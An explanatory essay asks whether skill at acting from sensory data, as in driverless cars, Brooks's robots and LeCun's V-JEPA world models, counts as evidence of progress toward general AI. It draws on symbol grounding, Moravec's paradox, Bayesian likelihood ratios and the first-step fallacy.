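# Whether skill at acting from sensory data is evidence of progress toward general AI

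## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks its builders never designed it for. There is no agreed test for it, so people who want to know how near it is look for signs in existing machines. They have long argued over whether one such sign is grounded competence, which here means skill at choosing actions from sensory data about a real or simulated world. Game-playing programs, self-driving cars and robots all act on data from cameras, screen pixels or other sensors, and some of them do it very well.

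Some writers hold that intelligence grows out of acting in a world, so they count a robot that copes in an unfamiliar kitchen as better evidence of progress than a program that passes exams. Others regard sensory skill as narrow skill, meaning that a system performs well only on the tasks and in the conditions for which engineers built or trained it. Still others expect software that works with language and abstractions to become general first and gain perception later, so they would not take a clumsy robot as a sign that AGI is far off.

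### An exchange about a driverless car

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, had a short version of this dispute in August 2012. It began after Vicarious, a company whose machine-learning software imitated computational principles of the human brain, announced a $15 million funding round on 21 August. Good Ventures (2012), the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led the round and posted the press release on its website. The next day a user named lincolnquirk, who feared that other investors would follow, opened a thread titled *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*.

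One commenter thought the money might go the way of nanotechnology funding, which was meant for molecule-sized robots but ended up paying for chemistry. Someone suggested that the equivalent here would be narrow AI and machine learning, and someone else agreed, adding "the occasional driverless car, which is really pretty amazing". The remark about driverless cars started the argument. A commenter, identified in a later reply as billswift, thought a working AGI was more likely to come from "expanding or generalizing from a working driverless car" than from an academic program, and that improving the "judgement" of a working narrow AI was the more plausible route.

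Hardly anyone agreed with this. One reply compared the idea to deriving Legoland by generalizing a single blue brick. Another commenter said that generalizing one's code never leads to AGI and that driverless cars were no exception, though "free-form machine learning algorithms at hedge funds" might be some cause for worry. Somebody pointed out that the driverless car had itself come from an academic program. A better argument concerned how much of the world a car has to model. A skeptic said that driving requires only a limited model. A defender answered that roads are part of the wider world, so sooner or later an engineer will notice that a car serves its passengers better if it understands their wider concerns. The skeptic replied that the engineer would take the simpler route and track the passengers' habits or their smartphones. Much of the remaining disagreement was over whether general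 intelligence is anything more than a large collection of specialized modules.

No one who replied about the car named an observation that would change their mind. The participants disagreed about what a working driverless car would be evidence of, not about what such cars could do in 2012. They had no common way of saying what the evidence supported or how strong it was. One participant usefully asked whether billswift's intuition came from "the tighter tie to reality that a driverless car would have".

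### Grounding, embodiment and competence

The tie to reality is called grounding, a connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which starts from a strict definition of a symbol system. Such a system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules combine and recombine the tokens purely by their shape, and an observer can systematically interpret the whole as meaning something. But that interpretation is in the observer's head. The symbol grounding problem is how to make the meaning intrinsic to the system when each symbol leads the system only to other symbols.

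Harnad gives the example of a Chinese dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. If a person who knows no Chinese tried to learn it as a second language from this book alone, every definition would lead to more characters they didn't understand, without end. Learning this way would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a language they already know and a lifetime of experience. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, and that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help. On his account, a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position as the learner with no first language.

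Harnad's proposed solution is to build symbols up from the senses. A system first forms what he calls iconic representations, internal analogs of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. These are enough to tell two horses apart. To recognize something as a horse, the system must reduce the icons to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn those features from labeled examples. The name "horse" is then causally connected to horses. If "stripes" is connected to stripes in the same way, a new symbol defined as "zebra = horse + stripes" inherits both connections, and someone who knows the definition could recognize a zebra the first time they see one.

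The zebra example is the part of the scheme most attractive to anyone on billswift's side, since it shows how a few sensory categories might give a system many concepts for things it never met through its sensors. However, the scheme is a sketch, and Harnad reports no working system. The general ability would have to come from moving beyond naming animals to combining names into propositions.

The scope of the problem is also disputed. Harnad's first example was the Chinese Room of the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person producing fluent Chinese replies by following rules for shuffling characters, without understanding a word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) rightly separates the two arguments, noting that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's covers only symbolic AI and comes with some hope of a solution. In Searle's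 version, as Müller recounts in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), the whole system still fails to understand Chinese after someone adds cameras and microphones. A reader who accepts Searle's argument will therefore see no understanding in a self-driving car, however well it drives. The car could still be progress toward AGI, because the usual definitions of AGI concern what a system can do.

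Embodiment is a different matter from grounding. It means having a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. People who praise the driverless car's tie to reality tend to run embodiment, grounding and competence together, and simple cases pull them apart:

- A thermostat has a sensor and an effector, so it is embodied after a fashion. Its skill amounts to switching a furnace on and off.
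- A camera takes in the world without grounding anything. The image in a camera, as Harnad observes, has no meaning of its own; someone has to interpret it as standing for a horse.
- A network that reliably names horses in photographs has names with a connection to horses, which is grounding of the elementary kind in Harnad's scheme. It has no body and does nothing. Harnad in fact left motor skills out of the account, on the assumption that the sensory story would carry over.
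- An automated dictionary may perform perfectly with no grounding at all. Harnad concedes in a footnote that if ungrounded symbols deliver all the performance engineers want, the engineers have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning, though robotics and machine vision might gain from it.

A driverless car has a body and considerable competence, and it plausibly has grounded states for pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, but these don't show how broad its abilities are. Harnad's Total Turing Test is much more demanding, because it requires a machine to show the full range of human linguistic and sensorimotor capacities together.

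Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical ability counts. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. A robot that cannot find the mugs fails Wozniak's test, but on the DeepMind scale this failure matters only if it comes from a non-physical weakness, such as poor reasoning about unfamiliar situations.

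### Moravec's paradox

Most adults can drive while thinking about something else, which makes driving confusing to reason about. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks also made it in the 1980s, and Brooks went on to build robots based on it.

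Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. All human skills evolved by natural selection, which has had longer to refine the older ones. Seeing and moving have been refined for something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Old skills also run mostly below awareness, so they feel effortless. How hard a task feels is therefore a bad guide to how hard it is to engineer. Recognizing a face feels easy even though it takes a huge amount of machinery in the brain, and algebra feels hard because the brain has so little machinery for it.

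Early AI researchers had programs that proved theorems and played chess, which educated people find difficult, and many of them wrongly assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The explanation is loose because it says that the difficulty of engineering a skill is roughly proportional to the skill's age, but gives no way to measure either. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which problems will turn out to be hard. This is a fair worry, since tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little comment. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will look like a paradox whatever the overall pattern is.

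Even if the paradox is sound, it is about difficulty, and a difficult skill may still be narrow. Evolution took a very long time to perfect catching a ball, but a machine that catches balls might have no other use. It therefore doesn't follow that a machine with good sensorimotor skills has done the part that took evolution a billion years and has only the veneer of reasoning left to add. Moravec was inclined to think something of the kind, and expected the bottom-up route through robotics to meet the top-down route through reasoning programs more than halfway. Harnad rejected the picture of two routes meeting and argued that the only viable one runs "from the ground up".

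### How much an observation should move an opinion

Probability theory has a standard way to say how strong a piece of evidence is. Take a hypothesis H and an observation E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. Bayes's theorem gives P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and a matching expression for the case where H is false. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

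posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds on H before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The change depends on how much better H predicts the observation than its rivals do, not on how impressive the observation looks.

Let H be the hypothesis that a certain driverless car runs on a general learning method, one that could learn many unrelated tasks with little extra engineering. The alternative is that it runs on narrow methods. Suppose a reasonable person starts at odds of 1 to 9 on H, a probability of 10%. The company then demonstrates the car by having it drive for an hour through a busy district that its engineers have mapped in detail. Later, an outside group takes the car to a city where it has never driven, with different signs and road markings, and allows it the few days of practice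 that a visiting human driver might need. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Observation | Probability if the method is general | Probability if it is narrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the demonstration | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | about 12% |
| Fails the demonstration | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | about 4% |
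| Copes in the new city | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | about 31% |
| Fails in the new city | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | about 3% |

The successful demonstration raises the odds only from 1:9 to 1.2:9, because narrow systems usually pass it. Careful mapping and a lot of engineering for one district would probably have produced the same hour of driving. Failure in the new city divides the odds by four, which is between seven and eight times as large a change on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying and dividing by the same number count as equal steps. A success there would have moved the odds just as far in the other direction, so failures are not inherently stronger evidence than successes.

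A failure can be weak evidence too. Suppose the car got lost in the new city because its cameras were too poor for it to read the signs. A general learner with the same cameras would probably fail as well, so the probability of failure under H might be 0.7 instead of 0.2. The ratio is then 0.875, and the probability of H falls from 10% to about 9%. Real driving records contain many failures that are ambiguous in this way.

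Selective reporting can make a good test nearly uninformative. If a company tries the new city twenty times and releases film of only one success, the relevant observation is that at least one run in twenty succeeded. Assuming independent runs, a narrow system with a 20% chance of success each time has a probability of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99%, of succeeding at least once. A general system is almost certain to do so, and the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 4 to about 1.01. Repetition also weakens the evidence, though less severely. A second hour on the same mapped streets adds little to the first, because anyone who has seen the first hour expects the second to go the same way whichever hypothesis is true.

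Harnad described a similar case decades before the current robots. A "scene-understanding" program would describe the events in a picture and answer questions about who did what and why, but then get wrong whether a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. A programmer could have anticipated the earlier questions, so the good answers were weak evidence of understanding. The blunder was strong evidence against it, because people who understand telephones do not make that mistake. Harnad also complained of an "irresistible tendency to overinterpret toy task performance". In these terms, that is the habit of asking how well general intelligence would explain a success without asking how well anything else would.

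The method is limited because someone has to supply the probabilities. Two people who disagree about how far narrow engineering can go will put different numbers in the third column and draw different conclusions from the same drive. That is still an improvement on the 2012 exchange, because it is now clear what they disagree about, and engineers can measure how often systems known to be narrow pass a given test.

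### What "progress" means

The calculation also needs a definite hypothesis. "This is progress toward AGI" is too vague because it has at least three meanings, all of which appear in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*.

Progress can mean a more general learning method. One commenter had the impression that machine learning was finding "domain-general ways of learning and reasoning", and another cited a paper that had applied the same new strategy to understanding images and parsing sentences. But a commenter with some industry experience said that most of the work in a typical project went into specialized preprocessing that is useless for a different class of inputs. The relevant evidence for progress in this sense is how well the method works on a new task.

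Progress can also mean building a component that AGI will need. A participant who doubted that narrow AIs would ever generalize into AGI still thought that "they contain parts that can be used to build one". The network that learns to recognize horses in Harnad's scheme is such a part, because it supplies categories to a larger system but has no general ability itself. Whether AGI will need a given part depends again on the definition of AGI, since a machine that only has to do non-physical work may have little use for a pedestrian detector.

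Or it can mean that AGI will arrive sooner, which lincolnquirk worried would happen mostly through increased funding. In lincolnquirk's scenario, the Vicarious deal would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. A third of the money would go to basic research on AGI capabilities, paying for about 1,500 person-years. Anything "resembling progress" could then attract a few hundred more. A skeptic replied that 1,500 was small compared with the roughly 150,000 person-years that had probably gone into AI already. Another commenter objected that work on AI in general is very different from work on AGI. On lincolnquirk's account, a demonstration can bring AGI closer even if it contains no new idea, as long as investors believe in it.

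The same result can be evidence of progress under one of these meanings and not under another. Billswift's claim that AGI would come from generalizing a driverless car is about method, or at least about one system being developed from another, and the commenter who made the Legoland joke was denying that claim. The remark about useful parts is compatible with both positions. If the imaginary car passes its demonstration and then fails in the new city, the failure is evidence against a general method, but the car's pedestrian detector may still be an excellent component for some later robot. The film of the demonstration could hasten the arrival of general AI by bringing in money for research on it, or delay it by drawing good researchers into ten years of mapping streets, as the commenter who brought up nanotechnology would have expected.

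## The view that acting from the senses is the road to general intelligence

Billswift's hunch about the driverless car had academic precedent. By 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose group at MIT built small mobile robots, had come to think that most of AI rested on a mistake. The usual programs reasoned with symbols, and their designers assumed that somebody else's vision system would one day supply them. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. To build such a system, engineers have to connect it to sensors and motors from the start, so that it gets all its knowledge from the sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action.

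Harnad, who published his account of symbol grounding in the same year, wanted the senses to supply better symbols. Brooks, however, reported that his group soon stopped needing traditional symbols once it had committed itself to grounding. He made the point in the title of a companion essay, *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He used the example of elephants to answer critics who complained about everything his robots couldn't do. Elephants can't play chess, and Brooks thought it unfair to dismiss their intelligence for that reason.

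### The argument from evolution

Brooks's main reason for starting with sensors and motors is how long evolution took to produce each ability. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago. Humans have existed in roughly their present form for 2.5 million years, but farming is only 19,000 years old and writing less than 5,000. Brooks infers that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he means the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Because this ability took most of evolution's time, he concludes that it is the harder part.

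Moravec explained his paradox in much the same way. Brooks concluded that researchers should work on the hard part, sensing and acting, first and expect the rest to follow comparatively easily.

### A robot built in layers

Brooks built such robots with the subsumption architecture, in which each layer connects sensors to motors. Engineers get one layer working, leave it unchanged and add another on top. In a classical AI system, by contrast, they have to join many modules before the machine does anything.

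Allen, the group's first robot, had sonar sensors and could measure how far its wheels had carried it. Its first layer kept it from hitting things by treating each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with a strength that fell off with the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes as vectors, and if the total was large enough, the robot moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen whenever something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then it scurried away.

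The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading and added this to the push from nearby obstacles. The sum replaced the first layer's command to the motors. The stopping reflex worked as before.

A third layer used the sonar to look for distant places and steered toward them. Allen also added this layer's heading to the pushes away from obstacles, so it did not go exactly where the layer steered it. The layer therefore had to check where Allen had gone from the wheel measurements and send corrections.

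Allen could cross a cluttered room and steer around the furniture without a stored map. Brooks's slogan for this was "the world is its own best model". The world is always complete and up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need an internal copy. In later robots, a message from a higher layer replaced the lower layer's signal for only two clock ticks, less than a tenth of a second, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

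A more ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The part that found cans never signaled to the arm that it had found one. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. So a person could hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found one.

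These machines did a lot with very slow processors, but they are weak evidence about general intelligence. Brooks's colleagues programmed the behaviors by hand, and fifteen of them controlled Herbert's arm, all to get hold of soda cans. Good narrow engineering fully explains Herbert. The architecture was more flexible than it looks, since another robot, Toto, built and used maps of its surroundings without storing them centrally. But Brooks conceded that his approach and the classical one both offered only "vague hopes" about generalizing. The problems he listed as unsolved included getting more than a dozen or so behaviors to cooperate and automating the construction of new ones.

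Brooks also disliked the obvious test for generality, which is to change the robot's environment. People at his talks would bet that some change would make the robot do the wrong thing. He called the taste for obscure test cases "puzzlitis" and said that catering to it makes a robot more complicated and less robust. He has a point about obscure cases, but anyone who wants to know whether Herbert is a step toward general intelligence must eventually test it in a rearranged office. The only alternative Brooks offered was to keep building robots that do more.

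### Learning a world model from video

Later holders of the view want machines to learn what Brooks's group wrote by hand. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognizing images, has built a research program around world models, which are learned predictors of how the world will change, including in response to actions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), a Meta project with LeCun among its core authors, takes up his challenge of getting machines to "learn to understand the world and learn to act largely by observation". On this account, people cope with unfamiliar situations by using an internal model to predict what their actions will lead to, and a machine with a similar model could plan how to do unfamiliar tasks.

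Recordings of robots in action are scarce, so a model trained only on them stays small. Video is plentiful, but it doesn't record anybody's motor commands, and much of what it shows is unpredictable. A program that has to predict the pixels of the next frame must guess the position of every blade of grass in a field. LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the missing part of a video instead of the picture itself. V-JEPA 2 learns as follows:

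1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, their representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists together with markers for the positions of the missing blocks. It outputs a guess at the missing representations.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct representations. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guess closer to them.

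Training minimizes ‖P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)‖, the sum of the absolute differences between guess and target. Here y is the complete clip, x is the clip with blocks missing, m marks the gaps, E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. The slow copy keeps training from adjusting the target directly. Otherwise, the networks might reach zero error by giving every clip the same useless representation.

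This setup lets the encoder drop details like blades of grass and keep things like the path of a moving object. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a change from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then froze it. They then trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. The recordings had no labels for what task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded. The predictor learned how the representation of a scene changes when the gripper makes a given movement.

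The experimenters give the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would produce, and compares these with the representation of the photograph. It then samples again around the best candidates, ten times. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. The system takes about 16 seconds to choose each movement.

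The team tried this on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model trained to imitate over a million demonstrations and then trained further on data from the same kind of arm.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 (cup / box) | Octo (cup / box) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
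| Pick up and place | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Both systems always reached an empty position. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task, which supports LeCun's complaint about predicting pixels.

Because the laboratories were new, this was a real out-of-distribution test, though a mild one. The arm was the same type as in training, and the experimenters tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For pick-and-place, they also gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one showing the object in the gripper and the other showing it near its destination, so the robot never had to work out the order of the steps. The same encoder was also useful for different kinds of work, which is more impressive. With a small network added, it predicted what a person cooking would do one second later, scoring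 39.7 on a measure where the previous best system scored 27.6. A method tuned only for robot arms would probably not have done this.

### What the 2026 successors measured

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by LeCun, revised the encoder to capture finer detail. A group at Meta and the Mila institute in Quebec then used this encoder for a much larger robot model. LeCun did not co-author that work, but it is the most thorough test so far of whether his approach improves with scale.

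Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. They measured how far each model's predictions drifted from reality over nine steps, in scenes it had not seen. The best error achievable with a given amount of computation C followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is an error that no amount of computation removes and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The team fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it then predicted the errors of the two larger ones closely. On real-robot scenes it was off by about 0.0006, where the errors themselves are above 0.2.

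Abilities also appeared in a regular order as training computation grew. In a simulated kitchen, models could move the gripper to a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations. No model could push an object toward a target before about 10²². The obstacle result needed a change of method as well as scale, because models showed no clean improvement with size until they were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

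On a real Franka arm, given a single photograph of the final state, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place. The pick-and-place figure is lower than in 2025, when the model was also given intermediate photographs. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its success rates were 53% on pick-and-place, 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. They warn that the comparison is loose, because π0.5 received its goals in words and had different training. They suspect that it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the training data.

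A smooth curve of this kind makes the method a better investment but doesn't make it more general. Researchers have found similar curves for image classifiers, which are narrow systems, so such a curve is only slightly more likely if the method is general than if it is narrow. Zholus and colleagues also estimate that their models are close to the floor E under the present training and data, although predicting further ahead lowered the floor. The training set also included recordings from robots of the same type as the real robot.

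There is better evidence that LeCun's approach yields a useful component. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that feeding V-JEPA 2's representations into a vision-language-action model raised success rates by 7.4% on a standard set of simulated tasks. On a real bowl-moving task, the combined system beat the original with a fifth of the demonstrations.

### Learning from experience

V-JEPA 2 learned mostly by watching video. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal), focus instead on learning by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has relied on human data and that the supply is running out. They say that most of the text that could still improve a strong system has already been used in training or soon will be, and that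 the text doesn't contain new theorems or technologies because nobody has discovered them yet.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas chatbots mostly handle short episodes. The agents would act on their environment directly instead of only talking to people. Their rewards would be grounded, meaning that they come from measured consequences. A report that a cake was tasty from somebody who ate it is a grounded reward, while an expert's approval of the recipe after only reading it is a human prejudgment. A system that learns from the expert's judgment cannot discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Finally, the agents would plan with their own world model and correct it whenever a prediction failed.

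The argument for grounding is partly historical. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained to reproduce the best human thinking of its day. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by making predictions and checking them against the world. Silver and Sutton say that without such contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

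On this view, generality comes from the variety of the world. Silver and Sutton cite an earlier hypothesis, which they helped to write, that maximizing even one simple reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complex environment can require many different skills. The hypothesis depends heavily on the environment, since a program that learns to win at Go needs only the skills Go requires, which don't include conversation.

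Silver and Sutton, two of the most prominent advocates of learning by acting, acknowledge that reinforcement learning agents mastered Go, StarCraft and the manipulation of a Rubik's cube but never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended world. Language models, trained on human text, reached what Silver and Sutton call "a sweeping level of generality". This is awkward for the view that grounded competence is the road to AGI. They answer that the next systems will combine the older agents' ability to discover new knowledge with the breadth of language models.

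Their notion of experience also has little to do with bodies. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which had no camera and no body to control. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, an environment that gave it feedback. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

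### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some neuroscientists go further and hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make this case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 workshop. Their first reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also see the complex behavior of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees as evolutionarily continuous with that of people. Finally, they argue that an agent that explores and changes its environment would get rewards and punishments that mean something to it, and could learn from these to adapt when the environment changes.

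The first reason is weak. The known intelligent agents also eat and are made of cells, yet few people regard either as a requirement for intelligence. Animals show that intelligence is possible with a body, but not that it requires one, because evolution has never produced anything without a body.

*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) uses a more specific piece of evidence, the kitten carousel, to support its claim that embodied AI is the necessary next step toward AGI. In this experiment, which Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963, one kitten could move around and thereby turn a carousel, while a second kitten rode in it passively and received the same visual input. Only the active kitten's vision developed normally, which is good evidence that kittens need to act in order to learn to see. But V-JEPA 2's encoder, like the passive kitten, learned without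 moving anything. It was trained on a million hours of video, and 62 hours of robot recordings were then enough to make it useful for control. Even those recordings were of an arm that people had operated remotely. Machines apparently don't need to act in order to learn to see, at least for reaching and grasping.

It is also unclear how much the hypothesis excludes. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they are autonomous, keep an identity over time and have a body that interacts with the physics of their world. Paolo and colleagues also include a network router that learns from the traffic passing through it. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because the recommendation systems learn almost entirely from interacting with users. By that standard, a software agent that works on a computer and learns from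 the results would also qualify. The claim that AGI needs embodiment is then easy to accept, but it is no longer a reason to build robots or to treat their skill as evidence of progress toward AGI.

Fellous and colleagues suggest that embodiment may turn "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, into "actual" general intelligence. If the two differ in what they can do, a test could in principle tell them apart. The paper mentions short-term adaptation, lasting memory and the ability to reorganize one's own control systems as possible differences. But if both would behave the same way, the distinction is closer to Searle's and doesn't bear on AGI.

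If the hypothesis is true, a system without any kind of body cannot be generally intelligent, whatever exams it passes. But acting capably through a body may not be sufficient for general intelligence, so a robot that does so has met only one requirement out of an unknown number.

### What each would count as progress

Suppose a robot arm that could already stack cups is now able to open jars too. Brooks would count this as progress if the arm opens jars reliably in an ordinary messy kitchen and can still do everything it could do before. He would count it even if an engineer wrote the jar routine by hand, because he expects intelligence to accumulate from such additions.

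In LeCun's program, progress means a general way of learning sensory skills, so the ability to open a jar is not enough by itself. A handwritten routine for opening jars would count for very little, and so would one learned from ten thousand demonstrations with jars. The interesting result would be a model that had learned how lids behave from general video and could plan the task from a photograph of an open jar.

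Silver and Sutton would ask whether the arm learned to open the jar through its own attempts, with the lid coming off as the reward, and whether it kept improving afterward. They would be at least as pleased with an agent that learned to design better materials this way and never touched a jar. Fellous and colleagues take animals as their model, so they would look at what happens when the lid sticks or a finger wears out. An animal with an injured paw finds another way to do things, often within minutes.

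A video of a robot opening a jar helps settle only Brooks's question, and only partly. Such videos are the most common kind of robotics news, so most of that news is evidence mainly for the version of the view that expects general intelligence to come from accumulating skills. That version also explains the least about how the skills would become general.

### Evolution's order and the engineer's

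Brooks infers how hard an ability is to engineer from how long it took to evolve. By his dates, 84% of the history of life had passed before fish appeared. Much of that time went into the chemistry of cells, which roboticists don't need to reproduce, although single cells do sense and move a little. Farming, writing and expert knowledge are recent and spread by teaching, not genetic change, so how quickly they arose doesn't show how much evolution they required. That leaves roughly half a billion years of animals, but digestion, immunity and reproduction were also evolving then, and nobody knows how to divide the time between those and sensing and acting.

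Sensing and movement had to evolve before abstract reasoning because every ancestor of human beings had to find food and reproduce. A creature that could reason but not move would have left no descendants. Engineers can keep a machine that cannot move running in a data center for as long as someone pays for the electricity. They can also give it a library of human writing from the start, which early animals did not have.

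Brooks anticipated a version of this objection, that evolution may have sped up because it had arrived at symbols, in which case engineers could start with symbols and skip the earlier steps. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, because symbols that nobody has carefully grounded will not match the robot's sensors and motors. This was reasonable in 1990 and is still a good argument about robots. But it does not show that a system needs sensors to do mathematics or law, and the wide range of tasks language models can do is strong evidence that work with symbols can come before sensing and acting.

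The best reply available now is that language models borrowed the results of the early stages rather than skipping them. Their training text comes from people with bodies, who had already sorted the world into cups, doors and other people before writing about it. If so, the models should be strong where people have written a great deal and weak where knowledge was never put into words, such as how hard to press with the fingers to open a stuck jar. They should also have trouble going beyond what people have found out unless they get new evidence. This reply saves a good part of the view, since it explains both why ungrounded systems can be so capable and what they lack. But accepting it means giving up Brooks's claim about the order of work, because engineers who can borrow the results of a billion years of sensing and moving don't have to reproduce them first. The new evidence also doesn't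 always have to come through the senses. AlphaProof went beyond its hundred thousand human proofs using only a proof checker to detect its errors.

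## The view that sensory skill is narrow skill

Someone can agree with Brooks that sensing and acting are the hard part of intelligence but deny that doing them well brings a machine closer to general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an autonomous car cannot submit a valid chess move when shown a board, and that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. Either system could improve at its own task for years without getting better at the other's.

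People can hold this view and still think the senses are important. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who have given the best-known arguments for it, both think human intelligence depends heavily on having a body. They object to treating each new success as a step toward general intelligence.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought optimism about AI rested on a mistake he called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus adopted the term and described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward AI ever since their first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this along with an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that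 the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

The analogy works because the monkey does get closer to the moon. A graph of its height would rise steadily until the monkey reached the top of the tree. Success so far therefore doesn't show how far a method can go, and calling it a first step assumes that further steps can reach the goal.

However, the tree analogy assumes the limit it is supposed to warn about, because everybody knows that a tree has a top but nobody knows where a given learning method stops. Dreyfus showed that early success doesn't guarantee later success. He also said that there is no reason to think researchers are making progress toward AI at all, which doesn't follow, because an observation with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 is still evidence. Primates' hands evolved partly for gripping branches, and hands of that kind eventually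 built the rockets that went to the moon, so a method that can't reach a goal can still produce something useful for reaching it.

Mitchell's history of the field includes an early sensory system, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. When the US Navy demonstrated it in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy was badly wrong, and its prediction was a clear case of the first-step fallacy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems. But Mitchell also calls the perceptron a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, so it would have been wrong to conclude in 1969 that it led nowhere.

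### Narrow and general intelligence on one scale

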